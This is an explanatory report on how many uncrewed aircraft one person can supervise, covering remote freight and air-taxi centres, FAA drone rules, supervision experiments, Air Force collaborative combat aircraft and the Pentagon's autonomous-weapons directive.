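The company argues that an always-on autopilot will prevent many fatal accidents in which pilots lose control or fly a working aircraft into the ground. This is plausible, but the autopilot would provide most of that benefit even with a pilot on board. The case for a remote centre therefore has to rest on other grounds, such as cost, staffing or the pilot's own safety.

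### Three air taxis for one supervisor

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, wants to carry passengers without a pilot. Its electric air taxi has four passenger seats and no cockpit. Staff on the ground, whom Wisk calls multi-vehicle supervisors, would watch the flights and intervene when necessary. Wisk has described each supervisor overseeing up to three aircraft, whereas Joby describes one remote pilot supervising one Caravan.

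Wisk's ratio of one supervisor to three air taxis is a design target, and there is little public evidence for it. Test flights of a single air taxi can show that the software flies well, but not that one supervisor can manage three aircraft when one has a problem.

How many aircraft one person can supervise depends partly on how often several need attention at once. In an example with invented numbers, each of three aircraft needs the supervisor for 5% of the flight, at independent times. Two or more would then need attention together about 0.7% of the time, or 26 seconds in an hour. That might be tolerable if the second aircraft could safely wait, but these times often coincide. A thunderstorm over the landing site would affect all three aircraft at once, and none could wait for long on a battery.

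Wisk can reply that an overloaded supervisor could pass an aircraft to a colleague. This works if the centre has spare people and the colleague can grasp the situation quickly, but employing spare people reduces the savings. If the software and the supervisor both fail, a cargo Caravan endangers people on the ground, and the air taxi also endangers up to four passengers.

### One pilot in command, one aircraft

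Under US aviation law, the pilot in command, who is responsible for the flight, does not have to be on board. During Joby's flights, the remote pilot was in command even with a safety pilot in the cockpit, probably the reverse of the arrangement at Northern Strike. The two pilots need to agree before takeoff who will be in command if the safety pilot takes over, because the safety pilot, who can feel the aircraft, may then be making decisions that a remote pilot 2,000 miles away is responsible for.

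The FAA's rules for small commercial drones, Part 107, more explicitly prohibit anyone from acting as remote pilot in command of more than one drone at a time. The FAA can waive this rule for operators that show they can fly safely without it. Drone light shows depend on such waivers because one pilot may be in charge of hundreds of drones. A light show is a poor model for freight, though, because the drones fly one rehearsed pattern in a closed-off area and the pilot can stop the whole display at once.

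### What Part 108 would change

The FAA's proposed Part 108, its general rules for low-altitude drone flights beyond the operator's sight, had not become law in early December 2026. The White House was still reviewing the final version, which the FAA was legally required to issue by 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The final text may differ from the August 2025 proposal, but probably not by much. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes a senior transport official describing the public version as "very much what's coming".

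Suppose a flight coordinator at a delivery company is watching eight drones when a medical helicopter approaches. The coordinator immediately decides whether to hold or divert the drones. The operations supervisor, who has final authority over all the flights, has already decided how many drones each coordinator watches, what training coordinators need and when the wind is too strong to fly.

This would place responsibility with the person who controls staffing and procedures, which is sensible if accidents come from decisions about them, as the one at Nogales partly did. But the operations supervisor may then be answerable for a flight that he or she is not watching. An investigator would have to establish whether the coordinator made a mistake or the supervisor had given one person too much to do, and the company would need to keep records that show which.

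Under the proposal, drones would usually have right of way over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*). The exceptions include the busier classes of controlled airspace, the most densely populated areas, and aircraft taking off or landing at an airport. Drone operators would then have less need to detect aircraft that do not broadcast, because the pilots of those aircraft would have to keep clear of the drone. But a small drone is very hard to see from a moving cockpit, so pilots often could not do this by eye. More than half of the original public comments addressed right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

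The proposed Part 108 would not cover the Caravans. A loaded Grand Caravan weighs about 8,800 pounds (4,000 kilograms), nearly seven times the proposed limit of 1,320 pounds, and it cruises far above the low altitudes the proposal is meant for. Part 108 would not cover air taxis with passengers either. Companies that want to fly larger aircraft from a remote centre will still need certification and operating approval by other routes.

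The European Union regulates drone flights according to their risk. Low-risk flights need no prior permission, while riskier flights usually need an authorisation based on a safety assessment. Flights that carry people fall into a "certified" category, which requires a certified aircraft, an approved operator and, where applicable, a licensed remote pilot. Flights by large cargo drones could also fall into this category if the authority judged that nothing less would control the risk. The European rules therefore already have a category for aircraft like Joby's and Wisk's, but many of the detailed requirements are still being developed.

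### Is one centre better than many cockpits?

A centre could make better use of pilots even if each pilot flew only one aircraft at a time. A freight pilot may fly to a small town in the morning, wait there all day and fly back in the evening. A remote pilot can finish the morning flight and immediately take another. Unlike a pilot flying alone in a Caravan, a remote pilot can also hand over to a colleague during the flight when a shift ends or if they feel ill.

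Colleagues in the room can also help in an emergency. If oil pressure starts to fall, one can look for an airport while another reads the checklist and a third calls maintenance. A lone pilot on board has to do much of this while flying. But colleagues can help only if they are free, and a company under pressure to save money may give them aircraft of their own. Handovers between pilots also add risk, as the Reaper's history shows, so a good centre would avoid them near an airport or during a problem.

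The strongest objection to a remote centre is that a single fault can affect every aircraft it supervises. On 28 April 2025, air traffic controllers in Philadelphia handling traffic for Newark airport lost radar and radio contact for up to about 90 seconds. The aircraft had crews on board who could keep flying and watch for other aircraft. If a remote centre lost its links to thirty Caravans, all thirty would begin their lost-link procedures at once, and controllers would have to clear space around them without being able to talk to a pilot.

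A second centre with separate power and data lines would protect against a fire or a cut cable, but not against a bad software update installed at both sites. It would also need staff. With one pilot per aircraft, a company flying thirty Caravans would need thirty pilots ready at the second site, which few freight companies could afford. The backup becomes cheaper if each pilot can supervise several aircraft for an hour while they fly to the nearest suitable airport and land, so a company could reasonably plan for more aircraft per pilot in an emergency than on a normal day.

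Pilots at a remote centre also know less about each airport. A pilot who flies to Durango every day learns how the wind behaves near the mountains and which radio calls are easy to miss. Joby sees it as an advantage that its Caravan needs no previous experience of an airport. That may be true for the landing itself, but the remote pilot still has to judge whether to attempt it. Companies could assign pilots to a region and have airport staff report the wind or animals on the runway. This should replace most of the missing local knowledge for scheduled freight between the same few airports. It would be much less effective for flights to a new place every day, especially if nobody there was trained to give these reports.

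## Experiments on how many aircraft one person can supervise

Wisk plans for one supervisor to watch three air taxis, Air Force crews have tried three or four drones at a time, and in one DARPA experiment a single person commanded more than a hundred small robots. These figures are hard to compare because the vehicles differ in how often they need a person and in what happens if nobody responds. A simple formula accounts for the first difference but largely leaves out the second.

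### A first estimate

Let N be the time for which a supervisor can leave an aircraft alone, and I the time it takes to deal with the aircraft when it needs attention. While the first aircraft flies by itself for time N, the supervisor can deal with N/I others, one after another. Counting the first aircraft as well gives the most that one person can serve:

maximum number of aircraft = N/I + 1

If N is four minutes and I is one minute, one person can supervise five aircraft. The supervisor spends a minute on each aircraft in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs attention again.

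Robotics researchers proposed this formula for ground robots and call the result "fan-out". Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, objected that it leaves out the time an aircraft spends waiting for its supervisor. They added a waiting time, W:

maximum number of aircraft = N/(I + W) + 1

If W is one minute, the same supervisor can serve only three aircraft. W includes the time an aircraft waits while the supervisor deals with another one, and the time it waits because the supervisor has not noticed that it needs help. The time the supervisor spends working out a solution is already part of I.

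Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast. Each aircraft in the example takes up 20% of the supervisor's time, so five would keep the supervisor busy for the whole flight, even with no waiting. They cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three aircraft would keep the supervisor below that level, and four would exceed it.

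W also depends on the number of aircraft, because a larger fleet produces longer queues. A waiting time measured with four aircraft therefore cannot be used in the formula without adjustment to predict how someone would manage ten.

### Why an average misleads

The basic formula works only if the aircraft take turns. Suppose instead that each of the five needs attention 20% of the time, independently of the others. At any moment, the chance that none needs attention is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%. Two or more therefore need the supervisor at once 26% of the time, or almost 16 minutes in an hour. The real figure would be higher, because an aircraft that has waited still needs its minute of attention afterwards.

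Like Wisk's air taxis in a thunderstorm, aircraft working in the same place tend to have problems at the same time. Smoke drifting over all five might, for example, make them need attention during the same six minutes of every hour, while each needs another six minutes at a random time. Each aircraft still needs 12 minutes an hour, so the average has not changed. Two or more now need attention at once for only about 11 minutes an hour, but for six of those minutes all five need it. If their needs were independent, all five would need attention at once for about one second an hour.

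A gust front or a jammer has the same effect. A supervisor who copes easily for 54 minutes of an hour can still lose an aircraft in the other six, even though the average workload for the hour would look acceptable.

### The problems nobody noticed

To find out how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Nine had some flying experience, but none had operated military drones in service. The drones followed planned routes, and the participants changed the plans when threats or targets appeared. Each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, a quieter one with seven such events and a busier one with 13.

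Three people used each of four versions of the software. The first showed the schedule as a table of text and the second as a coloured timeline. The third also highlighted busy periods and suggested ways to spread out the work. In these three versions, participants had to arm and fire the weapons themselves. The fourth armed and fired them automatically unless the participant objected within 30 seconds, which corresponds to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

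On average, the drones lost 264 seconds to unnoticed problems and 35 seconds to queues. Some participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, while others let one fly into a danger area. Including the waiting time lowered the estimated capacity in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was 36% even when the drones fired automatically.

The suggestions in the third version seem to have backfired. People became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and a change that removed one conflict sometimes created another. With only three people per version, the experiment cannot establish which design is best. The researchers also inferred that a participant had not noticed a problem if they were taking no action at all, so they may have counted some silent thinking as inattention.

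Still, unnoticed problems made up so much of the total that they probably mattered more than queues. Faster controls would shorten a queue but would not help someone who does not know that anything is wrong. That person needs a clear alarm, which the Nogales crew lacked when their engine stopped.

### One commander and a hundred robots

Designers can also increase the number of aircraft one person can supervise by letting the aircraft make more decisions among themselves. DARPA tested this in Arizona in 2018 in its CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment). One mission commander gave objectives to a group that included up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones. The drones shared information and divided up the work, and when communications failed they kept following the commander's earlier instructions. DARPA's announcement described how well the drones cooperated but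 gave no figures for the commander's workload or missed events. It is therefore evidence that a group can need less supervision, but it doesn't show how large a group one person could handle.

DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) did study the commanders. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Their team took part in the programme's final exercise in November 2021, in a mock town built for military training at Fort Campbell. The swarm's small drones and ground robots, which cost about $750 to $3,900 each, searched for printed tags that represented clues, bombs and hostile people.

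The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. To survey a building, the commander could select it, and the software would choose suitable robots nearby, which planned their own routes. Much of the mission followed a prepared plan, and the commander decided when to start each phase. Adams told Oregon State University that this was like a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments. An engineer at Raytheon BBN, which led the team, said in Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* that the operator dealt with the robots "as a collective, not as individuals".

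The commander was therefore supervising a limited number of group tasks rather than a hundred separate flights. If ten drones are surveying one building, the values of N and I should describe the survey as a whole, and the number of drones matters only when individual drones need help.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. They classed 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates as overload, which amounts to about half an hour in 17 hours.

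The data behind that figure have some large gaps. The headset was incompatible with the team's eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. Visual workload may well be the largest part of the total for someone who spends the whole mission looking at a virtual town. The noise meter also malfunctioned on every shift. On one rainy day, the team worked in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots.

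Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for three to eight hours a week. An ordinary soldier would probably find the job harder, at least at first.

One person could give the swarm its commands, but managing it took a team, contrary to IEEE Spectrum's report that people could do so "single-handedly". Other team members watched the robots for safety and changed the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. The experimenter relayed the commander's radio messages. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles, and simulated ones brought the total above a hundred. In the shift with the most vehicles, the two commanders ran the swarm together.

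Among the experiments here that measured people's workload, only OFFSET flew real aircraft. But neglecting a drone did little harm. A drone that finished its task flew back to the launch area and landed by itself, and one "killed" by a simulated enemy could return to the mission after a simulated medic revived it. An unattended Black Hawk with a load on its hook would be a much more serious problem, so the swarm's ratio of aircraft to supervisors does not apply to large helicopters.

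### From five drones to fifteen

Newer experiments have tested whether a better display lets one person supervise more aircraft. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a headset display that shows a miniature three-dimensional model of a city, with the drones flying around its buildings. The supervisor can watch the whole fleet, zoom in on one drone and steer it, or draw a new route for it. A list beside the model shows each drone's condition.

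Xu and colleagues first used the basic formula to estimate how many drones one person could supervise. In their simulation, each drone needed a person's attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of 25 seconds, which gave a maximum of 10.6 drones. Six experienced drone pilots then supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes each, while the drones inspected five buildings. The researchers paused the simulation three times per session, hid the display and asked the pilots questions, such as how many drones had stopped and why, with 1 as a perfect score.

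| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots' awareness of the drones' condition fell most as the fleet grew from five to ten drones, before it reached the limit the formula predicted. The number of inspections completed per drone hardly changed over the same range, so a manager who looked only at that figure would miss that pilots with ten drones knew much less about which ones were in trouble.

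With five drones, the pilots had time to improve the routes, but with 15 most of them left the drones alone until an alert appeared. One licensed pilot said 15 was a number he would "only do in a simulator". Xu and colleagues consider five to ten drones more realistic than 10.6, partly because radio delays and real danger would make each intervention longer.

Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013), in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, proposed a model in which each additional vehicle contributes less, until adding another reduces what the whole group achieves. The *FleetScape* results show the first part of this pattern. Multiplying the last row of the table by the number of drones gives totals of about 198, 382 and 482 points, so the second group of five drones added 184 points and the third only 100. The site had only 532 points to inspect, so the third group may have added less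 partly because fewer points were left, and not only because the pilots' attention was limited.

Six pilots are also too few for precise estimates, and seven minutes is too short to reveal boredom or fatigue. The fall in awareness is a good reason to test larger groups of pilots with five and ten drones, but it does not establish a safe maximum.

### Software that suggests what to do next

Software can also advise the supervisor which problem to deal with first. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, with one person supervising six simulated drones in a search for missing people. The drones divided up the area and flew their search patterns by themselves. Their image recognition software made too many mistakes for them to work alone, so the supervisor had to check each detection.

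The advising software showed up to three suggestions at a time, such as checking a particular sighting, helping a stuck drone or changing how the drones searched a type of terrain. To build it, the researchers recorded people doing the task and generated about 1,000 variations of those recordings, in which simulated supervisors made different choices. They then trained a machine learning model to predict which choices would lead to better searches.

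Participants found 20% more targets with the advice than without it, and the drones scanned 26% more of the search area. Workload ratings were almost the same, at 57.5 with the advice and 58.9 without it. Participants thought they could manage 7.5 drones with the advice and 6.8 without it, but nobody tried more than six. The gain in targets found was only just statistically significant, so another group might show a smaller benefit.

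The result seems to conflict with Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, where suggestions distracted people. One possible reason is that the newer software ranked immediate problems, while the older software led people to rearrange a future schedule. The tasks were also quite different. In an early version of the newer system, the advice had its own tab, and people who felt pressed to answer the drones' alerts often missed it. The researchers then put alerts and advice in one list.

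### Several people sharing many aircraft

A control centre can let several supervisors share all its aircraft instead of giving each person a fixed set. Whoever is free takes the next aircraft that needs help. NASA has studied this arrangement in simulations and calls it m:N operation, meaning that m people look after N vehicles.

In the earlier example, each aircraft independently needs attention 20% of the time. If two people supervise five aircraft each, at least one aircraft is waiting about 46% of the time. If they share all ten, this falls to 32%, because one person no longer sits idle while the other has two problems. Sharing helps much less when smoke affects all ten aircraft at once, because both people are already busy.

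Sharing supervision also creates work that the calculation omits, because whoever takes over an aircraft must first understand its situation. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure the time this took separately, because mouse movements showed which drone a participant had selected but not when the participant had understood its situation. Two people may also see the same alert and each assume the other is dealing with it. A simulation of shared supervision therefore needs to record handovers and missed alerts as well as workload. The display should let everyone see who is currently responsible for each aircraft.

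### What "one to five" tells a buyer

Suppose a manufacturer tells a fire service that one person can supervise five of its drones. If the claim rests on a fair test, someone managed five drones on a particular job, for a set time and under specific conditions. The test also suggests that each drone needed that person's attention for no more than a fifth of the time on average. The fire service still doesn't know how the supervisor would cope if all five needed help at once, or whether a less practised person could do the job.

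The number of aircraft one person can supervise can vary greatly with the task. Barr and colleagues cite research in which even experienced operators struggled with three drones when the work was demanding, while the OFFSET commanders gave orders to more than a hundred robots. Grosvenor and colleagues report that their software coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, but this does not show how many a person can supervise. Regulators may also allow fewer aircraft per person than the maker claims.

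A buyer should therefore ask for the values of N, I and W behind the ratio, and for the longest delays as well as the averages. It should also find out how many alerts the operators missed, whether those operators had helped to build the system, and who else was changing batteries, watching for traffic or answering the radio. The most useful test would be to give the service's own staff five aircraft and make several fail at the same time.

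In simultaneous emergencies, the number of aircraft one person can save depends on S, the time an aircraft can safely wait before someone starts to deal with it. If several aircraft need help at the same moment, the person can start on the first immediately, the second after time I, the third after 2I, and so on until S has passed. One person can therefore save S/I + 1 aircraft, rounded down. This is similar to the formula for normal operations, with S in place of N. An aircraft that can fly alone for an hour in clear air may be able to wait only a minute in thick smoke.

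A fire service might have 20 drones over one fire and four supervisors, each responsible for five. Smoke could blind all the drones at once. If each then needed three minutes of a supervisor's attention and could safely wait up to four minutes for it to begin, one person could handle only two drones, and the service would need ten people. The six extra people could do other work nearby, but they would have to take over within a minute. If the drones could instead climb out of the smoke and circle safely for 12 minutes while they waited, the original four supervisors would be enough.

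## Uncrewed combat aircraft directed from a crewed cockpit

The US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), from their own cockpits. The CCA would carry extra missiles and sensors into places where the Air Force would rather not send another pilot. A pilot supervising from a nearby fighter may keep a radio link when a distant ground station cannot, but is also flying and may be under attack.

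### Two jets in production and still in testing

The Air Force is buying two designs. General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury in October 2025 (the test aircraft are designated YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A). AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* reports that both companies received production contracts in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. At the time, the Air Force planned to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) reports that by September it was aiming for at least 500 by 2032. An Air Force colonel said each costs a third as much as an F-35A, which would be about $28 million.

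On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* attributes the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The Air Force and the company reviewed the crash together, and flights resumed on 21 May with corrected software.

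The autopilot is part of the flight autonomy, which other companies' mission autonomy software relies on to fly the aircraft. A fighter pilot can order a CCA to patrol somewhere else, but cannot correct a fault like this one with an order. The aircraft was also so close to the ground that a supervisor would probably have had no time to help.

Both designs have since fired a missile. In July, a YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. An Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert and the target was digital (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). In November, the YFQ-42A fired a missile from its internal weapons bay at another digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

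An Air Force unit that develops ways of using the aircraft has also flown the Fury outside the usual test programme. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the unit flew it on several sorties with crewed aircraft at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The Air Force's operational test centre, which does not report to the CCA programme, observed the exercise. Its findings would be more useful than the makers' announcements, but the article includes none.

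In December 2026, the Air Force sent two aircraft of each type to Florida for a harder test, Emerald Flag, their first exercise as part of a large force. The flight from Creech was about 1,785 miles (2,870 kilometres), according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*. Fighters and CCAs were to find, track, identify and attack simulated threats together.

### From the pilot's order to the missile

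In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A in flight, the first time a fighter pilot had done so with either CCA design. Crewed fighters had flown with both designs in the summer without controlling them, according to Centrum.cz's *Anduril a F-22 Raptor*. The F-22 pilot gave broad orders, which the YFQ-44A's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force did not disclose what these were.

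More is known about earlier flights with the MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics jet that stands in for a CCA. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot ordered it to fly a combat air patrol, change its waypoints and respond to a simulated airborne threat, according to Alert 5's *GA-ASI’s MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an F-22 pilot*.

For a patrol, the pilot might mark an area and an altitude. The software works out the route, speed and turns, and can also control where the sensors point. If it detects another aircraft, it sends the fighters a track, an estimate of that aircraft's position and movement. Someone then has to establish whether the track belongs to an enemy. After that, under the plan for Emerald Flag, a pilot or another authorised operator can assign the attack to a crewed fighter or a CCA, according to La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026).

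After that, the software takes over again. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said in DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) that a CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The pilot chooses the target and sets the limits, while the aircraft may choose the exact moment of release. In the same statement, White promised that the decision to release a weapon stays "exclusively with a human operator". The two claims are consistent if the human decides by ordering the attack and the aircraft only carries out that order when it releases the weapon.

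The July test followed this pattern, although no fighter pilot gave the order. In Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), an Anduril executive says that the software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reports that the operator was on the ground and that the aircraft did most of the work of locating the target. By Anduril's account, the aircraft did less, because its software received an existing track. The test is evidence that a CCA can fire a missile on an operator's order, but not that it can tell an enemy fighter from an airliner.

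In December 2025 Australia's air force went further by using a real target drone, which a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat hit with an AIM-120 missile. The MQ-28 flew with Super Hornet fighters while an E-7 radar aircraft had custody of it and passed on the target. Authority to engage was then transferred before the shot, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*. Boeing and the Australian government have not published the full control arrangements, so outsiders cannot tell who could have stopped the launch in the last seconds.

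### When the pilot is busy or shot down

A CCA on patrol can keep patrolling while its pilot deals with something else. If it finds a possible enemy, the pilot needs to respond quickly, but is most likely to be busy then because the same enemy may be threatening the fighter.

If the fighter directing an uncrewed aircraft disappeared, another fighter, a radar aircraft or a ground station could take over. The Air Force tested portable ground control stations in August 2026, according to Centrum.cz. In the first flight with an F-22 and an MQ-20, on 21 October 2025, the companies linked both aircraft and a ground station in one network. An L3Harris manager told Janes that they wanted it to work without help from operators on the ground or on the MQ-20's side. Such a network could also let ground staff take control, but the published accounts of the F-22 flights do not explain who would take over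 or how quickly.

The order of succession for control of the uncrewed aircraft has to be settled before takeoff, because the survivors of an attack will not have time to negotiate it. Everyone in that order also needs to see who currently has control. As with the Reaper's remote crews, a handover can go wrong if two people each believe the other is in charge.

Another problem arises if the pilot orders an attack and is shot down before the CCA fires. Carrying out the order would be defensible because a person chose the target, but nobody could cancel it if the target turned out to be friendly. Designers could give every attack order a short expiry time, after which the CCA would need a new order from whoever has taken over.

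The Air Force also promises that the operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times", but it can keep that promise only while the link works. When the link is lost, it can guarantee at most that the aircraft follows earlier instructions.

### The ground and the fighter compared

The Earth's curvature limits a direct radio link. If two antennas are h₁ and h₂ metres above flat ground, the distance in kilometres over which they can reach each other is roughly

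d = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

A ground antenna 10 metres high can reach a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) flying at 300 metres from about 84 kilometres away, while a fighter at 10,000 metres can reach it from about 480 kilometres. Hills shorten the antenna's range much more than the fighter's.

Keeping the fighter close to its CCA also helps against jamming. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a fighter 20 kilometres from its CCA delivers a signal 100 times stronger than an identical transmitter 200 kilometres away. A jammer in the same place would need 100 times the power to block the signal. However, every transmission can help the enemy find the fighter, a serious drawback for an aircraft like the F-22 that relies on stealth. Narrow radio beams reduce but do not eliminate this risk.

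Satellites remove the distance limit for ground stations. In one test described by General Atomics, an F-35 pilot sat in a parked aircraft and commanded an airborne MQ-20 through satellites in low Earth orbit. These satellites fly much lower than those traditionally used for the Reaper, so distance adds only about a hundredth of a second of delay. Delay matters little anyway for an order to patrol an area. A jammed or damaged satellite network would be a much bigger problem, and the crew of a nearby fighter could then be the only supervisors left.

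Supervising from the ground has a clear advantage in workload. In the October 2025 flight, the F-22 pilot commanded the MQ-20 from a tablet. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics vice president has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard. The February flight replaced the tablet with a different pilot interface, but the company gives no workload measurements to support its claims about it.

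The largest reported number of aircraft per pilot in these flight tests is two. In a training scenario in Florida, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Test* (2025). The Air Force Research Laboratory described reducing the pilots' workload as one goal, not as a result. The published accounts do not give the number of orders each pilot sent, the time these took or the number of alerts that went unanswered.

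The experiments on one person's attention suggest that a pilot might be able to supervise only a few CCAs. Suppose that flying the fighter takes half of the pilot's time, and that performance suffers once the pilot is busy for more than 70% of it. If each CCA needs attention for one minute in ten, the pilot can supervise two. If the fighter comes under attack and takes up all of the pilot's time, the pilot can supervise none. These figures are invented, but trials in a cockpit simulator could measure the real ones fairly cheaply.

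It would therefore make sense to divide supervision of the flight between the ground and the cockpit. Ground staff could supervise a CCA during takeoff, the long transit and landing, and pass it to a fighter pilot only for the part of the mission where being close is worth the extra work. The pilot could hand it back when the fight became too demanding, provided the ground link still worked.

### Helicopter crews and their drones

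Army helicopters have a longer history of this kind of control. In a 2006 test, the crew of an Apache attack helicopter controlled the payload of a Little Bird, a light helicopter that Boeing had converted to fly without a crew. Controlling the payload is a smaller job than directing the aircraft, because the crew can aim a camera while software or a ground operator keeps the aircraft clear of terrain.

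NATO divides these powers into five levels. At level 1, a crew receives the drone's pictures or data indirectly, and at level 2 it receives them directly. Level 3 adds control of the payload, level 4 adds control of the flight, and level 5 adds launch and recovery. An Apache has two crew members, so one can work with the drone while the other flies, but the pilot of a single-seat F-22 has to do both.

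Crews can also carry small drones and launch them in flight, as the US Army did with an ALTIUS drone from a Black Hawk in 2020. The helicopter can then stay behind a ridge while the drone looks over it. But the ridge that hides the helicopter may also block its radio, so the drone has to climb, use a relay or continue without contact. Losing the link matters little if the drone is cheap and carries only a camera. If it carries a warhead, its designers must decide what it may attack when nobody can contact it.

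Proposals in 2026 for uncrewed aircraft to accompany army helicopters raise the same question. These aircraft would also need more capable flight autonomy than a jet at high altitude, because they would fly just above the trees and have to avoid wires and rising ground without waiting for their supervisor.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central requirement of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is that designers must let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The first edition, in 2012, contained the same requirement. The January 2023 edition also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

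None of this requires a person to approve every engagement. A commander can exercise judgment by approving each target or by deciding to use a weapon against a certain type of target, in a certain area, for an hour. The 2012 edition defined an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", according to the Federation of American Scientists. The policy permits such weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some uses, such as defending a crewed ship against incoming missiles, are exempt.

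Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 edition, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". New Atlas is therefore wrong to report that US protocol forbids autonomous weapon release, if it means this protocol. The rule that a human must decide on every CCA shot comes from the Air Force's promise about this programme.

Such a promise is easier to change than a missing capability is to add. Just Security points out that some weapons could already act autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how the armed forces use them. If CCA software becomes able to find, identify and attack targets without help, a setting may be the only difference between a semi-autonomous aircraft and an autonomous one.

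Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not define an "appropriate" level of judgment or specify who decides. It also criticises the 2023 edition for replacing "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (Klare, 2023) says the new edition seems designed to make it easier to field such weapons, while Horowitz called it "not a major policy change". A flexible standard is reasonable for a policy that covers both missile defences and armed drones, but people outside the Pentagon cannot easily show that a particular weapon fails to meet it.

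A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. If it hasn't, the 2023 edition still applies.

### Permission for each shot

Whether an aircraft is autonomous is a poor guide to who decides to kill, because an aircraft that flies without supervision may still need permission to fire. A CCA that lost its link, for example, could finish its patrol and return to base with its missiles locked. Conversely, a pilot can steer an aircraft by hand while a defensive weapon on board picks its own targets.

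One argument for requiring a person to approve each attack is that a missile launch, like the opening of a cargo hook, is over too quickly for someone who is only watching to stop it. Approval also makes a particular person consider whether the track could be an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and that person can later be asked to explain the decision. Human Rights Watch regards human judgment as essential for complying with the law of war.

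But approval is a weak check if the pilot sees only what the software has selected. A pilot with three seconds to decide may approve almost any target marked in red. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as part of a weapon system. Under that definition, pilots would still approve attacks, but testers would also have to examine how often the software misidentifies targets. The interface could help by showing which sensors support the identification and by making refusal as easy as approval.

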